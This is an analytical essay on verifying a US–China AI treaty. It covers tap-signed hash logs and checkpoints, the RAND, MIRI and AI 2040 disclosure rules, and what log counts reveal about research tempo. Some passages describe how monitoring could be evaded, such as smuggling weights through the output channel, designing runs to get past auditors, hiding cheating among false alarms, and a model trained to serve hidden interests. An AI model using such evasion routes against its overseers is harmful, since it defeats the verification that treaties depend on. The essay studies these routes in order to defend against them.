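Cankaya describes two versions of the manifest, the operator's list of what each hash covers. The private manifest can contain a computation's tokens and intermediate results, and it enters the audit room when the verifier challenges a hash. The public manifest is optional and has only broad labels, for example that one range of hashes is an answer to a prompt and the next is a file download. "Public" here means that the operator shows it to the verifier, and the draft does not suggest publishing it to the world.

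The labels help the verifier choose which hashes to challenge. A hash alone doesn't reveal the content or its type, so without labels the verifier has to challenge long runs of hashes to be sure of getting a complete file. The operator could mislabel something, but an audit of the mislabelled hashes would reveal this.

A rival would probably learn more about research tempo from the labels than from the count, because the labels separate answers for customers from other work. If the treaty's parties wanted to keep their tempo private, they could omit the public manifest and accept less precise challenges.

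The draft also suggests, in a question to readers, that the taps sign the roots of a Merkle mountain range, which is a row of complete hash trees that grows as entries arrive. Eleven entries make trees of eight, two and one, and a twelfth turns the two smaller trees into a tree of four. The tops of the trees combine into a single root. If the operator's forwarding equipment drops the seventh of eleven hashes, the verifier cannot reproduce the signed root from the remaining ten and so learns that one is missing.

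These signed roots are much like the checkpoints of an ordinary log, except that the tap signs them instead of the operator. The verifier relies on the tap and may have built it, so the verifier could have kept a copy of the signing key. If the operator called a root a forgery, a third country or a journalist would have no reason to believe the root was genuine.

Both governments could instead sign every root, which should be easy because they hold the same hashes. Neither could then produce a false root without the other. If they published the signed roots, outsiders could reliably compare them without receiving any individual hash. Neither document proposes this, but nothing in the design would prevent it.

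Forks are less of a danger here than in an ordinary log. The rival's own device produces the hashes, so the operator cannot show its rival one version and keep another. A third treaty member, however, would need its own branch of the fibre or would have to accept what the other two told it. Splitters can feed more than two receivers, so a small group of states could all receive the same optical signal without publishing anything.

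### Who receives the evidence in other technical papers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper with several authors from the research organisation RAND, covers a wider range of methods. It describes six layers of verification: security features in AI chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Companies would declare their large data centres and what they use them for, and a verifier would check the declarations using technology that keeps the details confidential.

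The verifier "could be a government body or a third party", and the paper cites a precedent for each from nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other, while the International Atomic Energy Agency checks many countries. The paper leaves open which kind of organisation should be the verifier for AI.

In this framework, outsiders mainly supply information. Satellite images and open-source information could supplement the six layers, but the paper rates them as less robust. One of its example rules would require developers to publicly disclose their most advanced models, the computing power used in training, or the results of safety tests. This would make a few facts about each model public but leave the evidence for them confidential.

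They also argue that declaring who owns which data centres is less sensitive than declaring what the chips are doing. An enemy could use the locations to choose military targets, but the same risk did not stop the superpowers from exchanging the locations of their nuclear bases. By this reasoning, publishing a list of monitored sites would be easier than publishing a record of activity at each one.

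*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) describes a design closer to Cankaya's. All traffic passes through a device that records commitments to its encrypted form. Occasionally the verifier picks an output at random, and the operator has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted it well. A good prediction leaves little room in the output for the results of secret work. Hashing encrypted traffic should also make its contents much harder to guess, provided the verifier doesn't have the keys.

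| Source | Who receives the commitments | Where the checking happens | Readers outside the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cankaya and colleagues | Operator and verifier | Separate verification facility | Not discussed |
| Cankaya | Operator and verifier | Sealed room with systems for both sides and a third party | Not discussed |
| Baker and colleagues | A verifier, either a government body or a third party | Secure chips or jointly secured computers | Supply extra information; may receive public disclosures under one example rule |
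| *Verifying AI Compute* | Verifier | Enclosure controlled by one side, or a proof that hides the data | Abstract mentions none |

The engineers have mostly worked on how to satisfy a hostile government without giving it anything useful, so their silence about public access is weak evidence that publication would do harm. Rules on public access come from political proposals instead.

Even the verifier's identity is unsettled. A reader of the forum version of Cankaya's draft asked whether the United States and China would verify each other's data centres or leave all the checking to a third-party agency. In the draft, Cankaya asks readers where the verifier should be located and suggests a representative near or inside the facility. The choice of verifier affects publication, since an international agency with many member states would be more likely to receive requests for the data than a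 military office in Washington or Beijing.

Cankaya's discussion of false alarms provides an argument for some secrecy. A hash may fail to match because somebody cheated, because the checking software misjudged a case, or because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory. A one-bit error ended the Yeti 2022 certificate log, but browser makers could retire that log and keep using others. Two nuclear powers might react less calmly to a mismatch if they first learned of it from the press. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every bug as a deliberate violation.

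The opposite danger is that a government gets used to faults. A commenter on the forum version argued that a cheater could hide among the false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore them. Outside readers might notice a long run of unexplained failures that both governments preferred to overlook. Releasing audit results after a delay would give the parties time to find an innocent cause without letting them keep the record secret. The parties could publish the roots sooner, since the roots would not reveal most faults of this kind.

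### Cost and maturity

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts adding comparatively little. Storage is the largest cost they calculate. In their worst case, a data centre with 100,000 chips sends every token in its own packet and the device hashes each packet separately. Each year, the verifier would have to store 200 petabytes of hashes and the operator 1,260 petabytes of traffic. Hard drives for the traffic would cost about €22.5 million, which they estimate is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Hashing packets in larger groups and using ordinary compression could reduce the storage many times over.

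Cankaya's target is for the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. He thinks governments and companies will accept it only if it stays below the 10% limit. He also wants a system that treaty parties could deploy within weeks or months.

Nobody appears to have built the complete device. According to the paper, the design still needs testing on real equipment, and its software simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second. A typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. The individual parts are more mature. The German stock exchange's Frankfurt network uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its traffic, and researchers have built equipment that cleans network traffic at 100 gigabits per second. But neither system had to withstand two governments each trying to subvert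 it.

Another weak point is the need to repeat computations exactly. A commenter on the forum version objected that a single unpredictable component in the software would stop the results from matching, and that forcing every data centre to remove such components would push serious work onto unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that common software for running models already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for running models but not for training them, and Cankaya agreed that checking training is a different problem. He would start by checking the running of models, and audit new models after training. A treaty on automated research would need to cover both running and training, because AI researchers write code and also train models to test their ideas.

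The other papers are no further along. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* sketches a plan for a prototype. Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies in their six layers have not been built or stress-tested, and that a determined state could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research progresses substantially. They consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the most readily available layers because neither needs new technology.

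## AI 2040 and the MIRI draft agreement: opposite rules on public access

Two political proposals for an agreement led by the United States and China to slow AI development cover what the public may see. *AI 2040* would make almost all frontier research public as it happens. A draft treaty from MIRI would ban much of that research and send the evidence about the rest to an international agency and the US and Chinese governments.

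AI 2040 and MIRI's draft agreement have nearly opposite default rules for research, but they share several features. Both restrict access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), aim to protect users' data, and let the United States and China inspect each other's sites. MIRI's draft also allows the head of the agency to publish details in some circumstances.

### What Plan A would publish

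*AI 2040* is a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit. It describes Plan A, a course of action that the group recommends but does not predict. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the plan's aim as delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. In the scenario, it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario, says the two governments would move nearly all AI chips to licensed data centres that each side can audit. The project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project named "total research transparency" as the plan's second principle, after buying time.

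Plan A separates data centres that do research from those that only run approved models for customers. A research site is a campus where several companies have their own data centres. American and Chinese monitors make sure that each company logs its activity, and the information goes into three databases:

| Database | Contents | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque internal | Model weights, the values a model computes as it runs, some training data and settings | Nobody directly |
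| Transparent internal | Everything else, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning | Researchers on site |
| Public | Everything that enters or leaves the site | Anyone |

Under AI 2040's rules, an academic in Brazil who wants to know about a new training method could ask an AI model to search the transparent internal database and write a short report. The report would leave through a channel limited to about one megabyte per second, and she would have to bid for space on it at auction. A copy would go to the public database, so her competitors could read it too. AI 2040 predicts that almost every algorithm would quickly become public in this way. Members of the public could also buy computing time on the site, run experiments on partly trained models and watch training runs progress.

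The limit on the channel is meant to stop anyone from smuggling out the weights. According to Astral Codex Ten, this would take decades, but at one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file using the whole channel would take only about 12 days. Either the models of the 2030s are hundreds of times larger than one terabyte, or the plan relies on competing traffic and on people noticing what is sent out.

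The customer sites would stay mostly private. People could send in any request, but only checked outputs of approved models could leave. Operators would have to log work in dangerous fields, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics, and guards would carry those logs to the research sites for safety researchers to study. Ordinary use could go unrecorded, though full privacy would apply only to models behind the frontier.

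Governments might still see much of what the public cannot. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that monitors could read almost anything people ask of an AI model, and that the plan reserves only a tiny share of the world's computing power for unrecorded use. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work if that share were much larger.

### Four levels of openness

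The AI Futures Project compares four possible rules for research sites and estimates how many new algorithms would leak under each. It calls the estimates very rough and notes that its staff are not security experts.

| Proposal | What leaves the research site | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except weights, some data and a little other sensitive material | About 67% |
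| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved and perhaps redacted, weights for customer sites, and the researchers themselves | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Weights for customer sites; researchers and auditors stay inside and cannot communicate out | About 14% |
| Shut it all down | Nothing, because large-scale AI research stops | Not applicable |

The figure for total transparency is below 100% because some progress consists of large datasets, which are harder to pass on than ideas. The gap between total and filtered transparency is only 20 points because researchers take ideas home with them. Keeping algorithms secret would mean confining the researchers. But the estimates do not cover how long a leak takes, and even a two-year secret could slow a hidden project.

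The project prefers total transparency because it worries more about bad regulation than about hidden projects. Regulators will have to judge safety cases, which are developers' arguments that a model is safe to train or use. If the evidence stays inside the companies, the best-informed experts will be employees with a financial interest in the outcome. Sharing it with rival companies would help, but all the companies would be biased against industry-wide rules. Publishing the evidence would let anyone check the argument.

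The other main reason is that secrecy makes it easier for companies and governments to abuse their power, for example by training a model to serve its maker's hidden interests. The authors also expect companies to race less for new algorithms if competitors can copy them at once.

One of their arguments for public logs is that a state planning a forbidden training run could study how a small team of auditors works and design the run to get past them. The state would find it much harder to predict what thousands of outsiders might look for. Certificate Transparency partly supports this argument, but a few specialists made most of the discoveries there, and they needed readable log entries.

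AI 2040 concedes two drawbacks of its proposal. Companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, because they could not hide the results. Leading companies and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose the proposal.

### Who gets what under MIRI's draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last decades. Training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller ones would not. A Coalition Technical Body would supervise the halt under an Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China.

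The table shows who receives what. The rows for Articles VII and XIII follow a version of the draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that version, the agency's name is ISIA.

| Provision | Information | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| III(3)(d) | Sensitive information needed for a debate | States that the Council invites |
| IV(2)(a) | Code, data and estimated computation for a planned run | Agency staff, under supervision |
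| IV(2)(b) | Training code, to check that its methods are on an approved list | American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| IV(2)(d) | Saved copies of the model during and after training | Agency, on request |
| IV(2)(f) | Information about declared runs | United States and China |
| VII | Declared workloads, power and network measurements, camera footage | Agency |
| XIII(2) | Which tests the agency runs on a model, and possibly a summary of the results | Officials of the parties |
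| XIII(3) | Detailed information, if it may help prevent human extinction | Parties or the public |

Most members would therefore learn much less than the two leading governments. *Article XIII* offers them summaries and lets them access models they did not train only if the owner agrees. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of a training facility.

Article XIII(3) lets the agency release details to the public if its Director-General judges that this may be needed to reduce the risk of advanced AI wiping out humanity. This standard is hard to meet for routine data but easy to meet in a crisis, since almost any serious violation of the treaty could qualify. If one state sent the Director-General two conflicting checkpoints, the Director-General could probably justify publishing both.

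It is less certain that this would happen. Under Article III, each member of the Executive Council can veto the agency's decisions, so one that had forked its log could try to block the release. Article XIII(3) does not require the Director-General to consult the Council first, and a veto would have no effect once the checkpoints were released. But the Council appoints the Director-General, who may hold back in the hope of a second term.

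MIRI gives practical reasons for limiting access. In a note to Article VII, it explains that parties will want inspectors to see only what they need to see, not military secrets or users' data. In a note to Article XIII, it quotes the rule that forbids International Atomic Energy Agency staff to disclose industrial secrets. Both are reasons to protect particular kinds of data, and neither is an argument against publishing a hash.

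The ban on research is the stronger reason for secrecy. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report the run. Progress can also come in jumps, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which by the same estimate cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2. The draft therefore restricts research that would make AI systems more capable, as well as research that would undermine verification.

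The two plans' disclosure rules conflict less than they appear to, because the plans allow different amounts of research. The AI Futures Project likens its "shut it all down" option to MIRI's proposal and writes that a shutdown would leave no research to make transparent. Governments could then rely on chip declarations and physical inspections. The main disagreement is whether frontier research should continue at all.

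### Whether publication would help secret projects

A hidden laboratory would benefit from Plan A because it could read the frontier's algorithms instead of discovering them itself. The AI Futures Project accepts this but hopes to limit the damage by having regulators slow the discovery of new algorithms. Most progress would then come from larger training runs, which a hidden laboratory with few chips could not copy. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project estimates that a state hiding 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to reach runaway AI progress.

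That defence is weaker if someone finds a method that needs few chips. Some readers of the plan also objected that people could apply published methods to models whose weights they have already downloaded. A government could later stop publishing, but people would still know the methods already published.

An episode in the scenario, quoted in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, shows the difficulty. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising early results in continual learning, which would let a model learn new skills while in use. Outsiders notice at once. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. After an angry phone call between the two presidents, both countries ban it.

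By then everyone has read the results. AI 2040 concedes that the method would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. Publication alerts regulators in time to stop licensed companies, but covert projects learn of the method just as quickly. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would check the method against a list of approved techniques before a large run started. Outsiders might never hear of the method, but they also could not tell whether the inspectors had made the right decision.

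### Whether governments would sign, and then listen

Séb Krier, a critic of the plan who once worked for the British government, doubts that states would accept it. The project's reply, *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, reproduces his objections. He thinks forcing companies to publish their algorithms would weaken property rights and remove the incentive to invest. He also asks, "Are they aware of how the Chinese state works?" in response to the promise that the Chinese public would see what its regulators were doing and why.

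The project answers that China is behind in AI, so the current race is terrible for China and a slowdown would appeal to it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds this uncertain, because the American lead is only about eight months and China is ahead in batteries, robots and much other manufacturing. One of the plan's authors replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

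Neither answer addresses Krier's question. A government may want a slowdown and still refuse to let its own citizens monitor its regulators. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged detailed missile data for years, but Russia objected when the United States wanted to publish it. For this reason, MIRI's rules would probably be easier to negotiate, although MIRI acknowledges that the political will for a halt does not yet exist.

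Published evidence may also change nothing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A has detailed mechanisms for revealing what companies do but no procedure for deciding what to forbid. The scenario leaves that decision to "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)". States normally sign agreements to limit the use of brute force in such disputes, so they may hesitate to sign one that only gives them more information.

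The author who replied defended the loose structure as better than the present situation and invited suggestions for a better structure. The project's answer to Krier adds that all the evidence behind a ban would be public, so anyone could check the regulators' work. That would help courts and opposition parties where they can act freely, but would do less in other countries. The plan's own list of possible failures includes regulators who defer to the companies they oversee.

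MIRI's draft requires inspectors from both countries to approve each medium-sized run. But if officials ignored a warning, outsiders might never learn there had been one.

### What confidential review was like for METR

On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a staff member at METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models for dangerous abilities, describes the drawbacks of secrecy. METR had spent months preparing its Frontier Risk Report on the chance that humans lose control of AI systems inside leading companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part.

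METR had to show in advance how each question related to that risk. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that humans cannot read, but it could not simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies decided what to redact. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss everything. Once the redactions were finished and the group could consult other specialists, those specialists raised a series of points the group had not considered. In a separate exercise, the one employee with access spent three weeks hiding his impressions from his manager.

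The staff member argues that total transparency would avoid this, because scientists would not have to know beforehand which facts mattered. Rules would also not need such precise wording if informed outsiders could see when a company violated their spirit.

METR would gain from wider access, but its account is first-hand and specific. It shows how confidentiality can weaken a review even when the companies cooperate and the reviewers are competent. The same could happen to outside witnesses who are allowed to see a treaty's records but not to discuss them with other experts.

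The author accepts that total transparency is "a very tall order", because it would destroy extremely valuable trade secrets and give up much of the American lead over China. A system of independent auditors seems more likely, and METR is trying to build one. But the author warns that anything less than full openness would make it harder to know whether powerful AI systems deserve trust.

This argument supports publishing research in a form people can study. It does little to support publishing checkpoints alone, because a root hash doesn't show how a company trained its model.

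### What the two plans imply for checkpoints

Neither set of disclosure rules covers signed checkpoints, so their consequences for checkpoints are a matter of inference.

Under Plan A, the pace of work at a research site would no longer be much of a secret. Anyone could watch training runs and see who was using the computers, so they would learn little more from the number of log entries. There would be no good reason to hide the site's checkpoints.

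Publishing the checkpoints would be useful because the Brazilian academic cannot read the internal database and has to trust that her answer comes from the same records as everyone else's. Plan A relies on American and Chinese monitors to ensure this, but the project concedes that the two governments could keep secrets from the world if they colluded. If the site published its checkpoints and supplied an inclusion proof with every record it released, she could check that the record was in the same log that other readers saw. A proof of 30 hashes is about a kilobyte, so the narrow channel could easily carry it. However, the two governments could still leave a run out of the log from the start.

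Even under Plan A, customer sites differ from research sites because their entry counts could show how much business a company has or when it moves chips from one use to another. A treaty could require checkpoints from research sites to be published at once and those from customer sites to be released later or only to the parties.

MIRI's draft is based on the view that the research itself is dangerous. If so, even the timing of the research may be sensitive. Article IV(2)(e) lets the agency pause a whole class of training runs if one of them shows worrying abilities. Suppose a log gains an entry for each approved run, about 40 a month, and the entries for one site suddenly stop. An outsider who knew which method the site was testing might guess that it had produced such abilities, and a covert project could then try it.

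That clue would be weak, because a power cut or a dispute over paperwork would leave the same gap. The United States and China would also know the reason already, so the purpose of the secrecy would be to keep it from states outside the agreement and from hidden laboratories. A short delay might not be enough, because a report that a line of research was worth stopping could stay useful to them for years.

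A treaty that restricted only automated research would fall between the two plans. Human scientists could keep publishing their results, so outsiders would still learn about many new methods. But outsiders would not learn how many experiments AI agents had run to find those methods, and the log might be the only exact record of that number.

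## What log size and timing reveal about research tempo

Inspectors could use an exact count of AI experiments to check compliance with a treaty, but spies could also use it to see how fast a rival was working. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this overlap is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit their weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but if it reveals too much, the watching state may gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping to the deal.

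Their argument is a bargaining model, simplified here with invented numbers and without the model's discount for delay. A state that secretly starts building a new weapon has a 10% chance of completing it before its rival can react. Having the weapon would be worth 50 more to the state than being caught and punished, and the attempt uses resources worth 1, so the state expects to gain 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. But it loses the treaty's benefits, worth 20, if the weapon succeeds and becomes known, or if the attempt fails and monitors detect it. If monitors detect a share *p* of failed attempts, the expected loss is 20 × (0.1 + 0.9*p*), which outweighs the gain once *p* passes about 11%. If the chance of quick success is 30%, that threshold rises to about 57%.

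A detection rate that high may require inspectors, overflights or detailed reports, all of which can also help the watching state in a war or an arms race. Past some level of openness, that state would rather attack or arm than keep the treaty. If this happens before *p* reaches 57%, no treaty can satisfy both sides.

In one of their cases, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited their largest warships, which spies could count without inspections.

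A checkpoint gives no one physical access to a facility, but Coe and Vaynman treat voluntary reports as a form of monitoring too, and note that a rival may draw inferences from them that the reporting state did not intend. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, add that there may be no trade-off if a method can show compliance without revealing anything extraneous. Whether a log's size is extraneous depends on the treaty. Inspectors need the count if the treaty caps the number of experiments, but if it bans certain kinds of experiment, the count is mostly a by-product of proving that the log is intact.

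*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument to an imagined AI agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and data centres keep tamper-evident records. Daley writes that even aggregate statements about chip use may reveal the cadence of a laboratory's experiments, and outages may reveal how reliable a country's computing is. Software that helps find a forbidden run can also help a rival make guesses about permitted ones. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) had already warned that small satellites and AI could make arms control harder in this way. Daley expects a cycle in which a state that fears such guesses restricts its data and its rival, now less certain of compliance, demands more access.

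He does not estimate how much a count would reveal, but simple arithmetic gives some idea.

### From checkpoint sizes to a daily rate

At a hypothetical research site, the log gains one entry whenever an AI agent finishes a task, and the site publishes a checkpoint at the start of each day. An outsider can subtract the log size in each checkpoint from the size in the next to get the number of tasks finished that day.

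| Checkpoint at the start of | Size | Entries added the day before |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 52,000,000 | – |
| Tuesday | 52,400,410 | 400,410 |
| Wednesday | 52,799,680 | 399,270 |
| Thursday | 53,800,510 | 1,000,830 |

She now knows that the site logged two and a half times as many tasks on Wednesday as on Tuesday.

How small a change she could notice depends on how much the count varies by chance. The simplest model is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. Its standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is the square root of the average. For 400,000 tasks a day, that is about 632. A 1% rise adds 4,000 tasks, more than six standard deviations, so she would spot it in a single day if she knew the usual average. If she had only one earlier day for comparison, chance would affect both counts, and the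 standard deviation of their difference would be about 894, so the rise would still be about 4.5 standard deviations.

Real activity would be noisier, mainly because agents' tasks are not independent. One researcher starting one experiment might set off a hundred tasks. If tasks came in independent batches of 100, there would be 4,000 batches a day, with a standard deviation of about 63 batches, or 6,300 tasks. A 1% rise would be too small to detect on any single day, but if it lasted, an average over about three weeks would probably reveal it. The jump to a million would still be about 95 standard deviations. Weekends, software faults and deliveries of new chips would add further variation, because each affects many tasks at once.

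The outsider's bigger problem is that the number of log entries can change without any change in the amount of research. Suppose the site does 200,000 jobs a day and its agents split each job into two tasks, each logged as an entry. If a software update makes them split each job into five, the daily count rises from 400,000 to 1,000,000 with no extra research. Agents that keep retrying a failed step could also inflate the count. A treaty could define an entry precisely enough to prevent some of these errors, but that would make the count more useful to spies as well as to inspectors.

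### What hourly checkpoints add

An average hour at the site has about 16,700 tasks, with a Poisson standard deviation of 129. That is a larger share of the total than for a full day, so hourly counts are worse for detecting small changes, but they show more precisely when something happened. If the site loses power for an hour, the daily total falls by about 4%, which could also happen on a slow day. The hourly counts show the log stop growing and then perhaps grow faster than usual as agents work through the backlog.

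| Hourly pattern | Likely explanation | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Counts rise each weekday morning and fall each evening | People start most of the work | The operator schedules jobs for those hours |
| No entries for three hours, then a surge | A power or network failure | Planned maintenance |
| Low counts for a week around a national holiday | Staff are away | A gap between projects |
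| Counts jump at 2 p.m. on Wednesday and stay high | A large project has started | New chips, or a change in how agents split their work |
| The evening fall disappears over several months | Agents no longer wait for people | Staff in another time zone have joined |

The disappearance of the evening drop in logged tasks may be the most revealing pattern for a treaty on automated research. Suppose the site logs about 24,000 tasks an hour by day and 9,300 by night. If the night figure rises to match the day figure, the agents probably need less human direction than before. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic (the American company that makes the AI model Claude), argues that only evidence from inside AI companies, not public benchmarks, can show how far AI is speeding up its own development. Hourly checkpoints would give outsiders a crude form of that evidence.

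An exact time also makes it easier to combine the count with other information. Daley mentions power consumption, satellite images, hiring, publications and supply-chain movements. An analyst could more easily match a jump in the count to a change in power use if the jump were known to have happened at 2 p.m. on a Wednesday rather than at some point in May.

### Why hiding the size is not enough

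The operator could leave the size out of its checkpoints and publish only the root. But if it signs a new root after every 10,000 entries, an outsider can count the roots and see activity rise, for example from 40 roots one day to 100 the next. Signing once a day prevents this, but anyone who obtains an inclusion proof can still estimate the log's size.

Suppose the site starts a new tree each midnight. The length of the longest proof then depends only on that day's count.

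| Longest proof | Entries in the day's tree |
|---|---|
| 18 hashes | 131,073 to 262,144 |
| 19 hashes | 262,145 to 524,288 |
| 20 hashes | 524,289 to 1,048,576 |

When the daily count goes from 400,000 to 1,000,000, the longest proof therefore grows from 19 hashes to 20. The outsider could probably learn this maximum length from a single proof for a randomly chosen task, because about 98% of entries have a proof of that length at both sizes. Only entries near the right-hand edge of the tree have shorter ones.

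The proof's length is only a coarse measure of the log's size. It grows by one hash when the log goes from 520,000 to 530,000 entries, but stays the same from 530,000 to 1,040,000. The proof also reveals the entry's position, which is more precise. If a task that finished a minute before midnight was number 999,300, the day's total was about a million.

One continuous log reveals less through proof length. At 52 million entries, its longest proof has 26 hashes, and that rises to 27 only after the log passes 67.1 million entries. Reaching that size would take 38 days at the old rate and 15 at the new one, so an outsider who noticed when the extra hash appeared could calculate only an average rate over several weeks.

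These leaks matter most if anyone may request a proof. If only the parties receive proofs, an outsider sees one only when someone shares it. An operator could also pad every daily tree to a fixed size with dummy entries, which would make the proofs the same length.

### What outsiders already know

Publishing a count does less harm if rivals can already get the same information. Harack and colleagues write that a verification method involves no trade-off if intelligence services would have discovered everything it might accidentally reveal. Coe and Vaynman expect a milder trade-off in a country with a free press, where civilian firms own the sites and much information is already public.

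Outsiders can estimate how much computing capacity a country has from the size and power use of its data centres, but it is harder to tell what the chips are doing. Harack and colleagues note that analysts find it very difficult to classify workloads reliably, even when they have substantial access to data on hardware use and nobody is trying to hide anything. *Our latest work*, a list of publications from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI development, includes two relevant newsletters from May 2026. One estimates the world's capacity for running AI models, and the other concludes that the leading laboratories do not yet use most AI computing power. Such estimates help analysts follow the industry over months or years, but they could not show that one site changed its pace on a particular day.

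Some laboratories publish more about themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out three things to track: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Raj (2026) reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August, and that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic also analysed more than a billion decisions its agents made in August.

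The hypothetical site is realistic in scale, since 30,000 agents each finishing 13 tasks a day would produce about 400,000 entries daily. If the treaty counted every decision as an entry, a billion decisions a month would produce about 32 million entries a day.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gave more details. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also gave the months in which Anthropic finished training three unreleased models: July, August to September, and September to October. An outsider could therefore learn roughly when each training run ended, but only afterwards and with Anthropic's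 permission.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything in the assessment that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and said the redactions were aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the exact causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

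Anthropic let METR publish the overall pace but withheld the causes. This is modest evidence that AI companies could tolerate public checkpoints, because a checkpoint's entry count doesn't explain why research has sped up. But according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the redactions also limited METR's ability to give more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Anthropic may well object to a daily count even though it has approved a yearly growth rate.

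Companies also choose which voluntary figures to release, when, and how to calculate them. KSL reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method. Checkpoints would partly correct these weaknesses, because an operator cannot revise a published log size without leaving evidence and has to publish the next checkpoint even in a bad week.

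Daily checkpoints from a leading American laboratory would therefore add precise timing to what outsiders already roughly know. A laboratory that publishes nothing about its work would lose much more secrecy under the same rule. The burden would also differ between states, and a government that tightly controls information would probably resist publication hardest.

### Who would gain from the figures

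The parties would have these figures anyway, so only outsiders would learn anything new from publication. States that never joined the treaty might benefit most, because they would see how fast the parties were working without accepting inspectors or disclosing anything in return. A government unsure whether to start a large AI programme might start one after seeing its neighbour's count double. These states could also keep the figures indefinitely. Daley wants agreements to limit how long a monitor retains data, because future AI systems may draw conclusions from old data that nobody can draw today. Parties can negotiate such a limit among themselves, but nobody can enforce it on readers of a public website.

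Investors could trade on the count. When METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, in what KSL described as possibly the largest offering ever. Traders would probably react to a sudden fall in a listed laboratory's daily count, even if the cause was a holiday or a software update. However, under a parties-only rule, officials in several governments would see market-moving figures before investors did. Publishing the figures to everyone at once would remove that advantage.

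Competing companies could see a sprint begin and bring forward their own release, but they would learn little about how to do better research. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, distinguishes companies' fear that competitors will get the insights behind their products from states' fear that rivals will exploit weaknesses in industrial or military systems. A log's size reveals almost none of those insights, but a record of frequent outages exposes a weakness. Anthropic has suggested that other laboratories regularly publish measurements comparable to its own, so some companies might accept a rule that exposed all of them equally.

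The hourly figures are the most useful to attackers. A saboteur could pick a time when the staff seemed to be away, then watch the next few checkpoints to see whether the attack had stopped the agents. A parties-only rule would keep this information from criminal groups and hostile states outside the treaty, though not from hackers working for another party.

### Whether a visible pace would reassure rivals

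Secrecy about tempo can be dangerous too, because a government that cannot see how fast its rival is moving may prepare for the worst. Harack and colleagues warn that an AI arms race could increase each side's sense of threat and even lead to war. Daley argues that two states might accept limited monitoring just to get warning of each other's moves, without either having to slow down. A log showing a steady 400,000 tasks a day could then keep both sides from mounting an expensive emergency response to a project that does not exist.

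This bargain depends on what the leading state expects to gain from its lead. Daley thinks it is most plausible when neither side can be sure that an advantage will last. If a large enough lead would be permanent and decisive, giving warning would help the state that is behind and harm the one ahead, so the leading state would have no reason to take part.

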